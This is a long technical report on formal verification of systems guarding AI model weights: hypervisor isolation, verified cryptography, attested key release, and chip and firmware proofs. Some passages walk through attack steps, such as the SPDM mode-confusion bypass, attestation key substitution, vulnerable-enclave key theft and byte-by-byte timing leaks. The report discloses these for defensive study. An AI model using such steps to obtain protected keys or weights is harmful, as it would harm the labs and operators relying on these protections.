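AWS built its Nitro Hypervisor in 2017 to run many customers' virtual machines on processors with many cores. Besides isolating the virtual machines, it ran device drivers, business logic and features specific to AWS. AWS had not designed it to be verified, so verifying all of it would have been very difficult.

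AWS instead moved the isolation into a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, and stripped the old hypervisor of its privileges. The hypervisor still decides which machines to create, how much memory they get and when they run. But it can no longer access a customer's memory or saved registers, and must send requests to the engine, which checks each one before acting. A bug in the old hypervisor might still stop a customer's machine from running, but shouldn't expose its data. The design follows what John Rushby named the *separation kernel* in 1981, a minimal component that enforces isolation and leaves every other decision to software outside it.

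Mulligan (2025) explains in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine's most important job is to control the second-stage tables. The engine also controls access to processor registers and devices. AWS wrote it in μRust, a restricted form of Rust that leaves out some features that are hard to reason about.

Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, lists four groups of properties proved in Isabelle/HOL:

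- *Confidentiality and integrity*: no unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data.
- *Functional correctness*: each verified *hypercall*, a request to the engine, does what its specification requires.
- *No runtime errors*: the code never stops because of an internal mistake.
- *Memory safety*: the code never reads or writes outside the memory it is meant to use.

The last three come from one kind of proof. Every function has a contract stating what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterward. The verifier works backward through the code to find the minimum condition that must hold at the start. For `x + y`, the condition is that the sum isn't too large for the computer to store. The proof then shows that the contract guarantees this condition and that the function always finishes.

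Amazon Science gives the contract for what happens when a virtual processor that is already running tries to switch itself on. The engine must return the error "already on" and leave the rest of the system state unchanged. The second requirement matters more for security, because without it code could return the right error and still overwrite another customer's memory.

Proving confidentiality requires the two-run argument. AWS wrote a more abstract specification, in which each hypercall is a single step, and linked it to the contracts by refinement. AWS then proved noninterference except for flows that the specification permits. In a separate theorem for integrity, it proved that operations on one machine do not change the private state of any other machine.

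Mulligan put the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines in December 2025, and they had grown to about 330,000 when AWS released the engine in June 2026. The count includes specifications of the processor and of the Rust code. *Isabelle/HOL*, an Amazon article about the proof assistant, reports that an ordinary laptop checked a version with a quarter of a million lines in half an hour.

The engine is always on for servers that use Graviton5, Amazon's 192-core general-purpose processor. InfoQ (2026) described the result as mathematically proven isolation between virtual machines, a broader claim than AWS has proved. At release, Saidi limited the claim to the hypercalls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues add power management, some utility calls and part of the handling of failed memory accesses to that list. They list two important functions as still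 to come: managing devices on PCI, the standard connection for add-on hardware, and the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers signals from devices. The proof also assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct.

AWS did the verification itself. It has published its proof library and a white paper on the assumptions, and Saidi says it plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. An outside review of the Nitro System was done in 2023, before the engine existed. Until outsiders have read the theorems, customers can infer little from the size of the proof, because a long proof can still establish the wrong property.

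### SeKVM

Li and colleagues had used the same division five years earlier on KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Their version, SeKVM, has a trusted core of about 3,800 lines of C and assembly, not counting a cryptographic library that other researchers had verified. The rest of KVM and the Linux kernel run with fewer privileges and cannot read a virtual machine's memory unless that machine shares it.

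The core's correctness proof has 34 layers and was written with the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. Each layer hides a detail from those above it. For example, real page tables form a tree with up to four levels. One layer contains a proof that changing one page's entry never affects another's, so all higher layers can treat the tree as a simple list. Other layers hide the details of the processor's copies of translations. The proof of noninterference at the top therefore only has to cover a much simpler machine.

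Unlike seL4's information-flow proof, this one covers several processor cores and devices with DMA. The verified core controls Arm's version of the IOMMU and lets each device reach only its owner's pages. While writing the proofs, Li and colleagues found a bug in the earlier, unverified version of their system: it did not erase the IOMMU's copies of translations after removing a page. A device could therefore have kept its access to memory that had gone to someone else.

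| | seL4 | Nitro Isolation Engine | SeKVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified part | Most of a microkernel | Core functions of a component beneath a hypervisor | The trusted core of Linux's hypervisor |
| Several cores | No | Yes, with separate proofs for the locks | Yes |
| Devices with DMA | Assumed absent or harmless | Device management not yet proved | Proved for the server's main memory |
| Use | In deployment for over a decade | On by default on Graviton5 | Research prototype |

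The research prototype has the strongest result of the three on device access, which matters most for accelerators. It was also fairly easy to keep up to date, since moving from Linux 4.18 to 5.4 took fewer than 100 changed lines outside the core and none in the core or its proofs. But Li and colleagues tested it on a server with eight cores and 16 gigabytes of memory, and they assume that virtual machines encrypt any data they send to devices.

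### Containers and the kernel they share

AI clusters commonly run jobs in containers, as OpenAI's research cluster did in 2024. Containers on the same machine share one Linux kernel, which controls the memory each can use. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, and nobody has proved that it enforces noninterference. One exploitable bug in the kernel can give a program in one container access to all the others.

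A proof about the hypervisor applies to a lab's weight server and a sandbox only if each has its own virtual machine. If they run in two containers inside one virtual machine, the Nitro Isolation Engine treats them as a single customer workload, so the proof doesn't cover isolation between them.

gVisor, the extra layer that OpenAI adds for riskier tasks, handles many of a program's requests itself, so that fewer of them reach the Linux kernel. It makes attacks harder, but it is also another program that has to work correctly. *Rethinking the confidential cloud through a unified low-level abstraction for composable isolation* (2025) makes this objection to stacking isolation mechanisms in general. Each mechanism handles one kind of attack, and each enlarges the trusted computing base.

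Firecracker, the software behind Amazon's Lambda and Fargate services, gives each workload its own small virtual machine. It relies on KVM in an ordinary Linux kernel, so a complete proof would have to include something like SeKVM. AWS engineers have instead checked parts of Firecracker with Kani, a *bounded model checker* for Rust. Kani translates a piece of code into a formula and searches for inputs that break a stated property. The engineers applied it to the code that limits each machine's disk and network traffic and to parts of the virtual device code.

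An invented function shows what this can catch. It is supposed to confirm that a block of memory requested by a virtual machine lies within that machine's memory:

```rust
fn inside(start: u64, len: u64, size: u64) -> bool {
    start + len <= size
}
```

The computer stores these numbers in 64 bits. If `start` is 2^64 − 4096 and `len` is 8192, the sum is too large to fit. In a typical release build it wraps around to 4096, and the function accepts a block that begins far outside the machine's memory. Kani checks all possible values and reports the overflow. Testing `len <= size && start <= size - len` instead prevents it.

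Kani checks each loop for only a fixed number of iterations, so it can miss a flaw that appears later unless it can also show that the loop always ends within that number. It also checks chosen functions one at a time, and even many such checks don't establish noninterference for Firecracker, because noninterference depends on how Firecracker's parts and the kernel work together. AWS also used Kani on the Nitro Isolation Engine, to complement the full proof. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, says that AWS took the same "security-first approach" with Firecracker, but he cites no comparable proof for it.

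### GPUs and fast interconnects

None of the three proofs covers workload isolation on accelerators. According to Wilson's slides, confidentiality extends to AI accelerators "by design". The supporting points are separate hardware, no operator login, contract terms and logs, which are useful but are not proofs. AWS presents its verified engine as a feature of Graviton5, and neither Saidi nor Amazon Science describes verified isolation for a machine with GPUs or other AI chips.

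A proof for such a machine would have to cover the IOMMU as well as second-stage translation, because GPUs use DMA to fetch data from the server's main memory. Researchers have verified this part in SeKVM, but AWS has not yet finished its proof for devices attached over PCI, which is how GPUs usually connect to a server.

The accelerator's memory is a separate problem, because the server's page tables don't control how programs on the accelerator use it. The accelerator has its own tables, which its driver and firmware manage. If two jobs share a GPU, or if one follows another and nobody clears the memory in between, weights can leak even when the hypervisor works correctly.

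High-speed interconnects let an accelerator or network adapter read memory on another device, often without involving either server's processor. Training depends on this for its speed. Settings in the adapters, switches and drivers determine whether a given read is allowed, so a proof about one server's tables cannot rule out a wrong setting elsewhere in the cluster.

A lab can avoid part of this problem by never placing weights and untrusted jobs on the same server. Isolation then depends on the scheduler, on clearing accelerator memory between jobs, and on dividing the interconnect correctly. Large training runs usually fill whole servers, so the restriction changes little for them.

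The existing proofs are better suited to sandboxes for code written by AI models, since much of that code needs no accelerator. A lab could run each sandbox in its own virtual machine on Graviton5. The parts of the engine that AWS has verified would then help prevent the sandbox from accessing other virtual machines' memory, but they would not block internet access that a network rule allows.

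## Can encryption and key release be proved correct?

Researchers can prove that encryption code computes the right function, and that a protocol gives a key only to a machine that meets stated conditions. Amazon, Microsoft and Mozilla already ship encryption code with the first kind of proof. A lab needs both kinds because memory isolation protects weights only while a program is using them. The rest of the time, the weights depend on encryption, and therefore on who can get the key. Neither proof shows that the software receiving the key is safe.

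### Releasing a key only to approved software

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes how a lab could run a model on a cloud provider's machines without letting the provider read the weights. The paper is a design guide with no proofs, and it does not say that Anthropic runs its own models this way.

In this design, the weights are unencrypted only inside a *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, a hardware-protected area whose memory the machine's owner and operating system are not meant to read. The attacker may control everything else, including the host computer, the network and the storage. The key reaches the enclave as follows:

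1. The lab encrypts the weights with a data key and encrypts ("wraps") the data key with another key that never leaves the key service. It puts the encrypted weights and the wrapped key in ordinary cloud storage.
2. The host starts the enclave, and the hardware computes a *measurement*, a cryptographic fingerprint of the enclave's software.
3. The enclave generates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt.
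4. The hardware signs an attestation document containing the measurement and the public key.
5. The enclave sends this document and the wrapped key to the key service over TLS, the protocol that also secures web traffic.
6. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with its policy. If the policy approves the software, the service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
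7. The enclave decrypts the data key and uses it to decrypt the weights.

An attacker on the host can copy every message but sees the data key only in encrypted form. The location of the key service affects who could get around this:

| Where the key service runs | Advantage | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| With the cloud provider | Built-in support for checking attestation | The provider, or a thief with the lab's administrator account, can change the policy |
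| On the lab's own machine | A thief in the cloud account cannot edit the policy | The lab has to protect the keys, check attestation correctly and secure an outside connection |
| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves protected memory | It is hard to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND's two highest security levels effectively require the enclave option. They also suggest keeping the key service offline for especially risky models, except when an enclave has to load the weights.

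### Proving the cryptographic code

The code that performs these steps has to compute the right function, stay within its own memory and take the same time whatever the secret is. Testing is a poor way to establish that it computes the right function. Cryptographic programs often split a 256-bit number into four 64-bit words. Adding 1 to a word that already holds its largest value should carry into the next word. If the code omits that carry, it fails on about one random input in 2^64. Random tests will almost certainly miss the bug, but an attacker who knows about it can choose an input that triggers it. A proof of functional correctness would rule out the bug.

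Correct code can still leak through its timing. This code checks a 32-byte authentication tag, which shows that nobody has altered a message:

```
for i in 0..32 {
    if received[i] != expected[i] { return false; }
}
return true;
```

The loop stops at the first wrong byte, so a longer run means more of the leading bytes are right. An attacker who can measure the difference can work out the tag byte by byte, in at most 32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses instead of up to 2^256. Safe code compares all 32 bytes before returning an answer. The corresponding proof shows that any two runs with the same public inputs but different secrets take the same branches and access the same memory addresses, which is a form of noninterference.

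HACL* is the best-known library with proofs of this kind. Researchers at Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University wrote most of it in a subset of F*, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and a compiler translates the F* code into C. Bhargavan (2026) explains in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that the proofs cover memory safety and functional correctness for most modern algorithms, and that Firefox and Linux use the generated code. About 245,000 lines of F* produce 135,000 lines of code. The source language also stops programmers from branching on a secret or using one as a memory address.

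EverCrypt, from the same project, puts HACL* and a set of verified assembly routines behind one interface and picks the fastest version that the processor supports. All versions meet the same specification, so the choice affects only speed.

Amazon's engineers worked at a lower level for AWS-LC, the company's general-purpose cryptographic library. They used the proof assistant HOL Light to prove the machine code for its large-number arithmetic correct, so the proofs do not depend on a compiler being correct. Microsoft Research describes a different approach for SymCrypt, the library behind Windows and Azure. The company writes new algorithms in safe Rust, which rules out many memory errors, and then proves in Lean that the code matches specifications derived from the published standards. Most of this work concerns *post-quantum* algorithms, which are meant to withstand attacks by quantum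 computers. Neither Rust's memory safety nor a proof of correct results rules out timing leaks, so those need separate checks.

Timing leaks are especially hard to rule out because a compiler may turn code without branches into faster code that branches on a secret. Bhargavan says that libcrux, a newer library from his company Cryspen, therefore has no formal guarantee against timing leaks in the compiled program.

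### The dispute over libcrux

Libcrux became the subject of a public argument in February 2026. The latest version of *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, another Cryspen library. Nine were in code without proofs, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs.

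One of the worst flaws was in the unverified part of hpke-rs. Some encryption methods need a new number, called a *nonce*, for every message. The library counted messages in a 32-bit variable, so after about 4.3 billion messages the count returned to zero and the nonces began to repeat. With AES-GCM, a common cipher, repeated nonces can let an attacker forge messages.

Bhargavan replied that bugs had repeatedly turned up in unverified wrappers and platform-specific code, while large verified components had stayed free of them. He acknowledged two recent bugs in libcrux, one of them his own, but wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Kobeissi's firm responded with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (Symbolic Software, 2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs" and describes three errors in the material for ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on a key.

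One error concerned *decompression*, which expands a small number *x* of *d* bits into a larger one. The standard and the specification differ in a single constant:

```
standard:       (3329*x + 2^(d-1)) / 2^d,  rounded down
specification:  (3329*x + 1664)    / 2^d,  rounded down
```

For *d* = 1 and *x* = 0, the standard gives 0, but the specification gives 832. The Rust code computed the right answer, so any attempt to complete the proof that it matched the specification would have failed. Nobody noticed because the build accepted that part of the proof without checking it. Another false statement, that certain 12-bit values fit into a single bit, went undetected because the build skipped slow proofs by default. Cryspen's documentation still listed that module as fully verified.

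Much of the disagreement is about what counts as verified code. Bhargavan's statement can be true of modules whose proofs a computer has checked, while Kobeissi counts modules that the documentation called verified. They also disagree about whether every change must pass verification before Cryspen accepts it. Bhargavan says it must, but Symbolic Software found no automated run that switched on the slow proofs.

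Kobeissi has the better case on the documentation, but the false specifications did not make the running code wrong. Bhargavan describes a similar pattern in HACL*, whose developers twice found errors in specifications over nine years, while users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that accompany the generated code. Cryspen has since begun rewriting its documentation, and Symbolic Software (2026) notes that the company fixed two further errors in its signature code that March. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that firmly sides with Kobeissi, Bhargavan told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories."

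Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified code. The two projects differed considerably in how they documented the limits of their proofs and in whether they ran the proofs automatically. A lab choosing a library should therefore ask which functions have proofs, which specification those proofs use, and whether a computer checks them after every change.

### An attacker who controls the network

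Even if the cryptographic code is perfect, the protocol can still send the key to the wrong party. Protocol verifiers usually assume an attacker who controls the network but cannot break encryption. This is called a *symbolic attacker*, or a Dolev-Yao attacker after the researchers who proposed the model.

Suppose a careless designer leaves the enclave's public key out of the signed document:

```
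enclave     -> key service:  sign(hardware, measurement), public_key
key service -> enclave:      encrypt(public_key, data_key)
```

Tamarin, one of the two main tools, describes each step as a rule with conditions and results, and searches backwards from the event that should never happen. Here that event is the attacker learning the data key:

1. The data key leaves the key service only in encrypted form, so the attacker needs the matching private key.
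2. The key service uses whatever public key arrives with a valid signed measurement.
3. The attacker can generate a pair of keys and can copy a signed measurement from the network.
4. No condition remains unmet, so Tamarin reports an attack. The attacker intercepts the enclave's message, replaces the public key and decrypts the reply.

The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic avoids this because the hardware signs the measurement and the public key together. In the same search, the attacker now needs a public key that the hardware signed for approved software. That software generates the private key and never sends it out, so this branch ends in a contradiction. If every branch ends this way, Tamarin has proved the property for any number of enclaves and sessions.

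ProVerif, the other main tool, translates a protocol into logical rules about what the attacker can learn and derives what follows from them. The translation simplifies the protocol, so ProVerif sometimes reports an attack that could not happen. Tamarin keeps more detail but may run forever unless a person supplies intermediate results for it to prove first.

*TNIC* (2025), which uses Tamarin to check a secure network card, notes that the symbolic model does not reason directly about strings of bits, and that analysing probabilities requires a *computational* model. A symbolic proof would normally miss the repeating nonces in hpke-rs, for example, because it assumes that encryption works, which the proof of the code has to justify.

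### TLS 1.3 and SPDM

TLS 1.3 carries the messages between the enclave and the key service. Researchers analysed it while it was still a draft, so its designers could fix flaws before anyone depended on it. *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2024) mentions one such flaw, which arose from the way parts of the protocol worked together and affected parties that prove their identity only after a session has begun. Bhargavan and Kobeissi, who are on opposite sides of the libcrux dispute, co-wrote one of the analyses of the draft in 2017 with ProVerif's creator, Bruno Blanchet. They used ProVerif for the symbolic attacker and another tool, CryptoVerif, for proofs that take probabilities into account.

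Weights have to move from the main processor to an accelerator, and the two devices need to authenticate each other. SPDM, a standard backed by Intel, NVIDIA, Google and others, lets a device prove its identity and report its firmware. NVIDIA's Hopper accelerators rely on it for confidential computing. Two devices can start a session using certificates, public keys exchanged in advance, or a secret key that both received during manufacture.

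In *Formal Analysis of SPDM* (2023), the same three researchers modelled these modes separately and proved their main security properties. They then built a single model of all three, expecting it to be secure, and Tamarin found a critical attack:

1. The attacker starts a session in certificate mode. The device proves its own identity but does not require the attacker to do so.
2. Both sides compute session keys from the messages they exchanged, and the device stores them.
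3. The attacker sends the final message of the secret-key mode, protected with those session keys.
4. The device has not recorded which mode it is in. It finds that the keys match and concludes that the sender knows the secret from the factory.

The attacker can establish a session that the device accepts as mutually authenticated without knowing any secret. Cremers and colleagues carried out the attack on the official reference implementation, and the body responsible for SPDM rated the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10. The attack requires the secret-key mode, which many devices that use SPDM may not support. Only two of the implementations the researchers could examine supported it, and the attack worked on both.

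In the repair, the device records how the session started and rejects a final message from the wrong mode. Both the standard and the reference implementation now include this check. Tamarin proved authentication and key secrecy for the repaired protocol in all three modes. The model has 71 rules, compared with 63 in an earlier Tamarin model of TLS 1.3. It took three to four months of work, and the proofs ran in under three hours.

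The 2023 proofs were correct, but they did not cover sessions that switch modes. Even a model that combined the modes could have missed the attack if it had described each mode as a fixed sequence of steps, because the final message of one mode could then never follow the first message of another. Cremers and colleagues advise rechecking earlier models of other large protocols for the same omission. They also warn that SPDM lets manufacturers add their own requests, and that a badly designed one could break most of the guarantees.

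### Intel TDX and attested connections

Intel TDX protects whole virtual machines from the hypervisor. To prove what such a machine is running, Intel-signed programs check the hardware's report and sign it with a key that Intel has certified (*Proof of Cloud*, 2025). The key service has to trust every link in this chain.

*Demystifying Attestation in Intel Trust Domain Extensions via Formal Verification* (2021) modelled the attestation process in ProVerif after Intel asked researchers for comments. Writing the model exposed several discrepancies in Intel's specifications that could have led to faulty designs. After these were resolved, ProVerif proved that an attacker could neither learn the protected secret nor pass off a false report as genuine.

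Three years later, *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2024) used a wider model that included the initialisation before attestation. When only the components that Intel says one must trust were assumed to be trustworthy, reports were no longer guaranteed to be accurate or recent, and secrets were no longer safe. As with SPDM, the earlier proof had covered too little of the system.

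Combining attestation with TLS has also caused problems. In some designs for *attested TLS*, a server sends attestation evidence in place of its usual certificate. The client learns which software is running, but not whose machine it is on. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) shows that an attacker can therefore divert the client to a different server. According to the IETF's draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), the attacker needs access to the attestation key of only one machine, anywhere in the world, and physical attacks on chips have made such diversions practical.

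In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) describe another attack, in which a client accepts evidence relayed from a different machine. They assume the attacker has obtained the temporary private key behind that evidence. Using ProVerif, they found that all seven existing ways of tying the evidence to the connection are insecure. They recommend attesting after the TLS connection is established, and some vendors have already made the change. The affected systems include one from Meta, which trains large AI models, but Meta uses it to protect users' data, not model weights.

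These claims come from an unfinished draft by the people who found the flaw, though others support the main result. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* lists the company's own product among the vulnerable ones. Van Lare (2026), whose employer sells a competing design, agrees in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the flaw exists, but stresses that it lies in the link between the attestation evidence and the TLS connection, not in the hardware.

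The key-release scheme is less exposed to these attacks because it does not rely on the connection alone. The key service encrypts the data key with the public key in the signed document, so an attacker who relays the messages can read the data key only if they have also obtained the enclave's private key.

### When the policy approves vulnerable software

Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software is safe. Suppose version 1 of a lab's enclave program has a bug that lets an attacker take control of it with a malicious input. The lab releases version 2 but forgets to remove version 1 from the key service's policy. An attacker who controls a host starts version 1 on genuine hardware, which signs an accurate attestation document. The key service releases the key, as its policy requires, and the attacker uses the bug to read the weights. This attack, which Pattern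 Labs and Anthropic call "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave", works even if the encryption and the protocol have been proved correct.

A model checker could verify that the key service never releases a key to a version the lab has withdrawn. This helps only with bugs the lab knows about. Withdrawing a version also can't take back a data key that an attacker has already obtained, so the lab has to re-encrypt the weights with a new key. Re-encryption doesn't protect any old encrypted copy the attacker kept.

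The permission to edit the policy needs as much protection as the key, because anyone with that permission can approve a program that prints the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a thief who takes over an administrator's account, finds the encrypted weights and, with one edit, grants himself permission to decrypt them. An SMT solver can check which accounts can make that edit, as it can for any other access rule. The lab also has to prevent enclaves in debug mode from receiving the key, because debugging tools can read their memory.

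The program that receives the key is therefore worth verifying too. It can be a loader that works for many models and rarely changes, which makes it a good candidate for proof. But the enclave usually also contains a Linux kernel and libraries such as PyTorch, and a bug in any of them could expose the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend removing every component that the loader doesn't need.

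## Can chips and firmware be verified?

Engineers can verify small processors, single circuit blocks and short pieces of security firmware, but nobody has published a proof that covers a whole AI accelerator. The key-release scheme depends on chips and firmware for attestation and protected memory. The published results come from chip makers, universities and open-source projects, not from AI labs protecting their weights.

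### The processor behind every software proof

A proof about a program needs a model of the machine that runs it. The model defines how each instruction changes the processor's registers and memory. A store instruction, for example, writes one value to one address and changes nothing else. The proofs for seL4 and the Nitro Isolation Engine both depend on such a model.

A real chip can do things that its formal model omits. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes an undocumented control bit in some AMD processors. A malicious hypervisor could flip the bit to corrupt a protected virtual machine's stack pointer, the register that tracks where a program keeps its temporary data. A model built from AMD's manuals would have omitted the bit, so a proof based on that model would have missed the attack. AMD has released mitigations.

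### What a root of trust does at start-up

A chip that has just received power has no software in its memory. It starts with a short program fixed in its circuitry, the *boot ROM*. On NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, a dedicated security processor runs this program and establishes the chain of trust before any other firmware may run, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. A component with this job is called a *root of trust*. In general it works like this:

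1. The boot ROM reads the next piece of firmware and computes its cryptographic fingerprint.
2. It checks the maker's signature on the firmware and stops if the signature is invalid.
3. It combines the fingerprint with a running measurement: `new = hash(old, fingerprint)`.
4. It starts the firmware, which treats the next piece the same way.

Changing any piece changes the final measurement. Later software cannot restore the expected value, because it would have to find an input that produces a chosen hash. The chip can sign this measurement as part of its attestation.

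The boot ROM is a good candidate for proof because it is short, everything else depends on it, and the maker can't patch it after manufacture. A verifier also has to decide which start-up steps an attacker controls. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes a flaw in which AMD relied on the motherboard's firmware to lock some memory-routing settings, although AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted. A model checker set up to treat the firmware as an attacker would have checked what happens when the firmware skips that step.

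### Proving properties of a circuit

Engineers describe a circuit at the *register-transfer level* (RTL), which defines what each register will hold after the next tick of the clock. Suppose a boot ROM reads a secret device key and then sets a lock that hides the key from all other software. An invented version in SystemVerilog, a common language for such descriptions, might contain this:

```
always_ff @(posedge clk) begin
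  if (reset || busy) idle <= 0;
  else               idle <= idle + 1;

  if (reset || idle == 1000) lock <= 0;
  else if (boot_done)        lock <= 1;
end

assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (reset) lock |=> lock);
```

The property in the last line requires that if the lock is on now, it is still on at the next tick, unless someone resets the block. The design violates this property because the block goes to sleep after 1,000 idle ticks, and the sleep mode clears the lock along with everything else.

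A *bounded* model checker makes one copy of the circuit's formula for each tick up to a set limit, joins the copies and has a solver search for inputs that break the property within that limit. With a limit of 100 ticks, it finds nothing wrong here, because the lock cannot fail until the idle counter reaches 1,000.

An *unbounded* proof can use induction. The solver considers every state in which the lock is on, whether or not the chip can reach it, and looks for one where a single tick turns the lock off. It immediately returns the state with `idle` at 1,000. Once the engineer removes that condition from the lock, no such state exists, and the lock stays on until a reset, however long the chip runs. Induction can also raise false alarms. If another part of the design always cleared the counter at 500, the solver would still return the state with 1,000 until the engineer proved, as an extra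 invariant, that the counter never exceeds 500.

*Equivalence checking* covers the next steps, in which software turns the RTL into logic gates and further tools rearrange the gates to save space or power. A checker pairs the registers of the versions before and after a step, and has a solver search for inputs that would give a pair different values. For example, a tool may replace `(a and b) or (a and c)` with `a and (b or c)`, which saves a gate. The two expressions are equal for all values of *a*, *b* and *c*. If the tool had produced `(a and b) or c` by mistake, the solver would return *a* = 0 and *c* = 1. Equivalence checking would not catch the sleep-mode bug, because the gates would reproduce it.

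These methods can establish that a block keeps its lock on or never starts unsigned code, but they are much harder to extend to a whole accelerator. A block with 1,000 one-bit registers has up to 2^1000 states, and an accelerator has far more registers. Engineers therefore check blocks separately and make assumptions about the neighbouring ones. The lock proof, for instance, ignores resets. If software elsewhere on the chip can reset the block without erasing the key, the key becomes readable even though the proof is still correct. Someone would also have to specify how the accelerator's memory, interconnects, power management and firmware should behave together. Finally, the proofs cover a design file, so they can't show that the factory made the chip that the file describes.

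### Ibex and OpenTitan

OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust that is in production in Chromebooks and data centres, according to lowRISC, the non-profit company that leads its development. Its main processor is Ibex, a small core that runs the open RISC-V instruction set. In January 2026, lowRISC's *Open Source Correctness Proof for Ibex* presented a proof that, given equivalent inputs, the circuit and a mathematical specification of RISC-V always produce the same memory operations in the same order. Anyone can rerun the proof with free tools.

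From this, lowRISC concludes that every security property of RISC-V also holds for Ibex. For example, if the specification forbids ordinary programs from reading privileged memory, the circuit prevents them from doing so. But the specification has no clock, and the proof covers only the order of operations, so the proof doesn't rule out timing leaks. It also has caveats about how the core fetches instructions, behaviour that the specification leaves open, and the exact configuration. lowRISC calls these caveats relatively minor, but a buyer should still check that the chip uses the configuration in the proof.

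*Comprehensive Formal Verification* (2025) reports that formal verification found about 30 bugs in CHERIoT-Ibex, a version of the Ibex core that replaces ordinary memory addresses with capabilities enforced by the hardware. Most of the bugs were in the new capability features. Four broke the rule that a program can never increase the rights of a capability it holds, on which the whole design depends. In its announcement, *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (Design & Reuse), lowRISC stresses that the proofs are unbounded, but also warns against relying on any one technique.

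The rest of OpenTitan depends mainly on testing. The OpenTitan website reports more than 40,000 test runs each night. Researchers have also written formal rules for where secrets may flow in the controller for the chip's one-time-programmable memory. According to IEEE Computer Society's *OpenTitan Security Verification*, checking those rules revealed a potential leak, which the project patched. In *Formally Verifying the Correctness and Safety of OpenTitan Boot Code using CBMC*, Søndergaard and Jensen (2021) applied a model checker to the first boot stage. They checked C code written for the project by their own and another student group, so their result provides little evidence about the firmware in today's chips.

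### Caliptra

Caliptra is a root of trust that is closer to AI clusters. Chip makers build it into data-centre processors, including GPUs and Google's TPUs, to give each chip an identity, measured boot and attestation. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) lists AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA as its founders. Google also trains large AI models itself.

The public evidence for Caliptra is mostly about testing. CHIPS Alliance's *Open source and CI-driven RTL testing and verification* describes automated tests of its processor core. The announcement of version 2.1 mentions "improved verification", but chip engineers use "verification" for testing as well as proof. Engineers may well have proved properties of individual blocks, but there seems to be no published proof of Caliptra as a whole. Because its design is open, outsiders could attempt for its core what lowRISC did for Ibex.

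### NVIDIA and SPARK

NVIDIA writes some of its security firmware in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada whose prover checks code against contracts, much as AWS did for the Nitro Isolation Engine. An invented contract for the last step of a secure start-up could look like this:

```
procedure Start (Image : Firmware)
  with Pre => Signature_Valid (Image);
```

This contract makes the prover reject any program that might start firmware without establishing that its signature is valid. Without it, SPARK can still prove that the code never writes outside an array or divides by zero, but it would also accept a boot ROM that skipped the signature check.

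NVIDIA itself claims little in writing. In *Maximum Security Vision*, an NVIDIA post about cars, Sundaram mentions SPARK in "certain firmware elements". NVIDIA engineers claimed more at the Black Hat security conference in 2025. According to Conference Intel's *How to Secure Unique Ecosystem Shipping 1 Billion+ Cores?* (2025), they described a formally verified separation kernel, written in SPARK, as part of the security of the more than one billion RISC-V cores the company is shipping. Security Point Break's *Resilience and Secure by Design Are Replacing Patch and Pray* (2025) reports that NVIDIA also wrote the boot ROM in SPARK.

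AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools, makes the strongest claims. Its *NVIDIA Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era* says NVIDIA has shown that its most critical components have no runtime errors and that its root-of-trust applications conform to their specifications. NVIDIA's customers can't check either claim without the code and the contracts. "Formally verified" may also mean much less here than it does for seL4, because a kernel with no runtime errors can still let one partition read another's data. When SPARK code calls code in another language, the prover checks that the call is allowed, but engineers have to test the results.

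Other NVIDIA firmware still has serious flaws. In November 2025 the company patched a critical one in the start-up firmware of its DGX Spark computer, which is unrelated to the SPARK language. The flaw let privileged users into protected areas of the chip, according to an alert from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre. The same update fixed an out-of-bounds error in that firmware, a type of mistake that SPARK proofs rule out.

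### Arm's confidential computing firmware

The most detailed public proof of this kind concerns Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which protects whole virtual machines, called *Realms*, from the hypervisor. Some of the researchers behind SeKVM worked on it with Arm. *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) explains that Arm kept the hardware simple and left most of the work to firmware, which makes the firmware worth verifying.

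The hypervisor still decides which memory a Realm gets. To hand over a 4-kilobyte block, it sends a request to firmware called the Realm Management Monitor. The monitor checks that the block hasn't already been handed over, and a smaller, more privileged program then marks it as Realm memory in a protection table. The hardware checks this table on every memory access, including DMA by devices, so the hypervisor can no longer read the block. The hypervisor can take the block back at any time, but the firmware first fills it with zeros.

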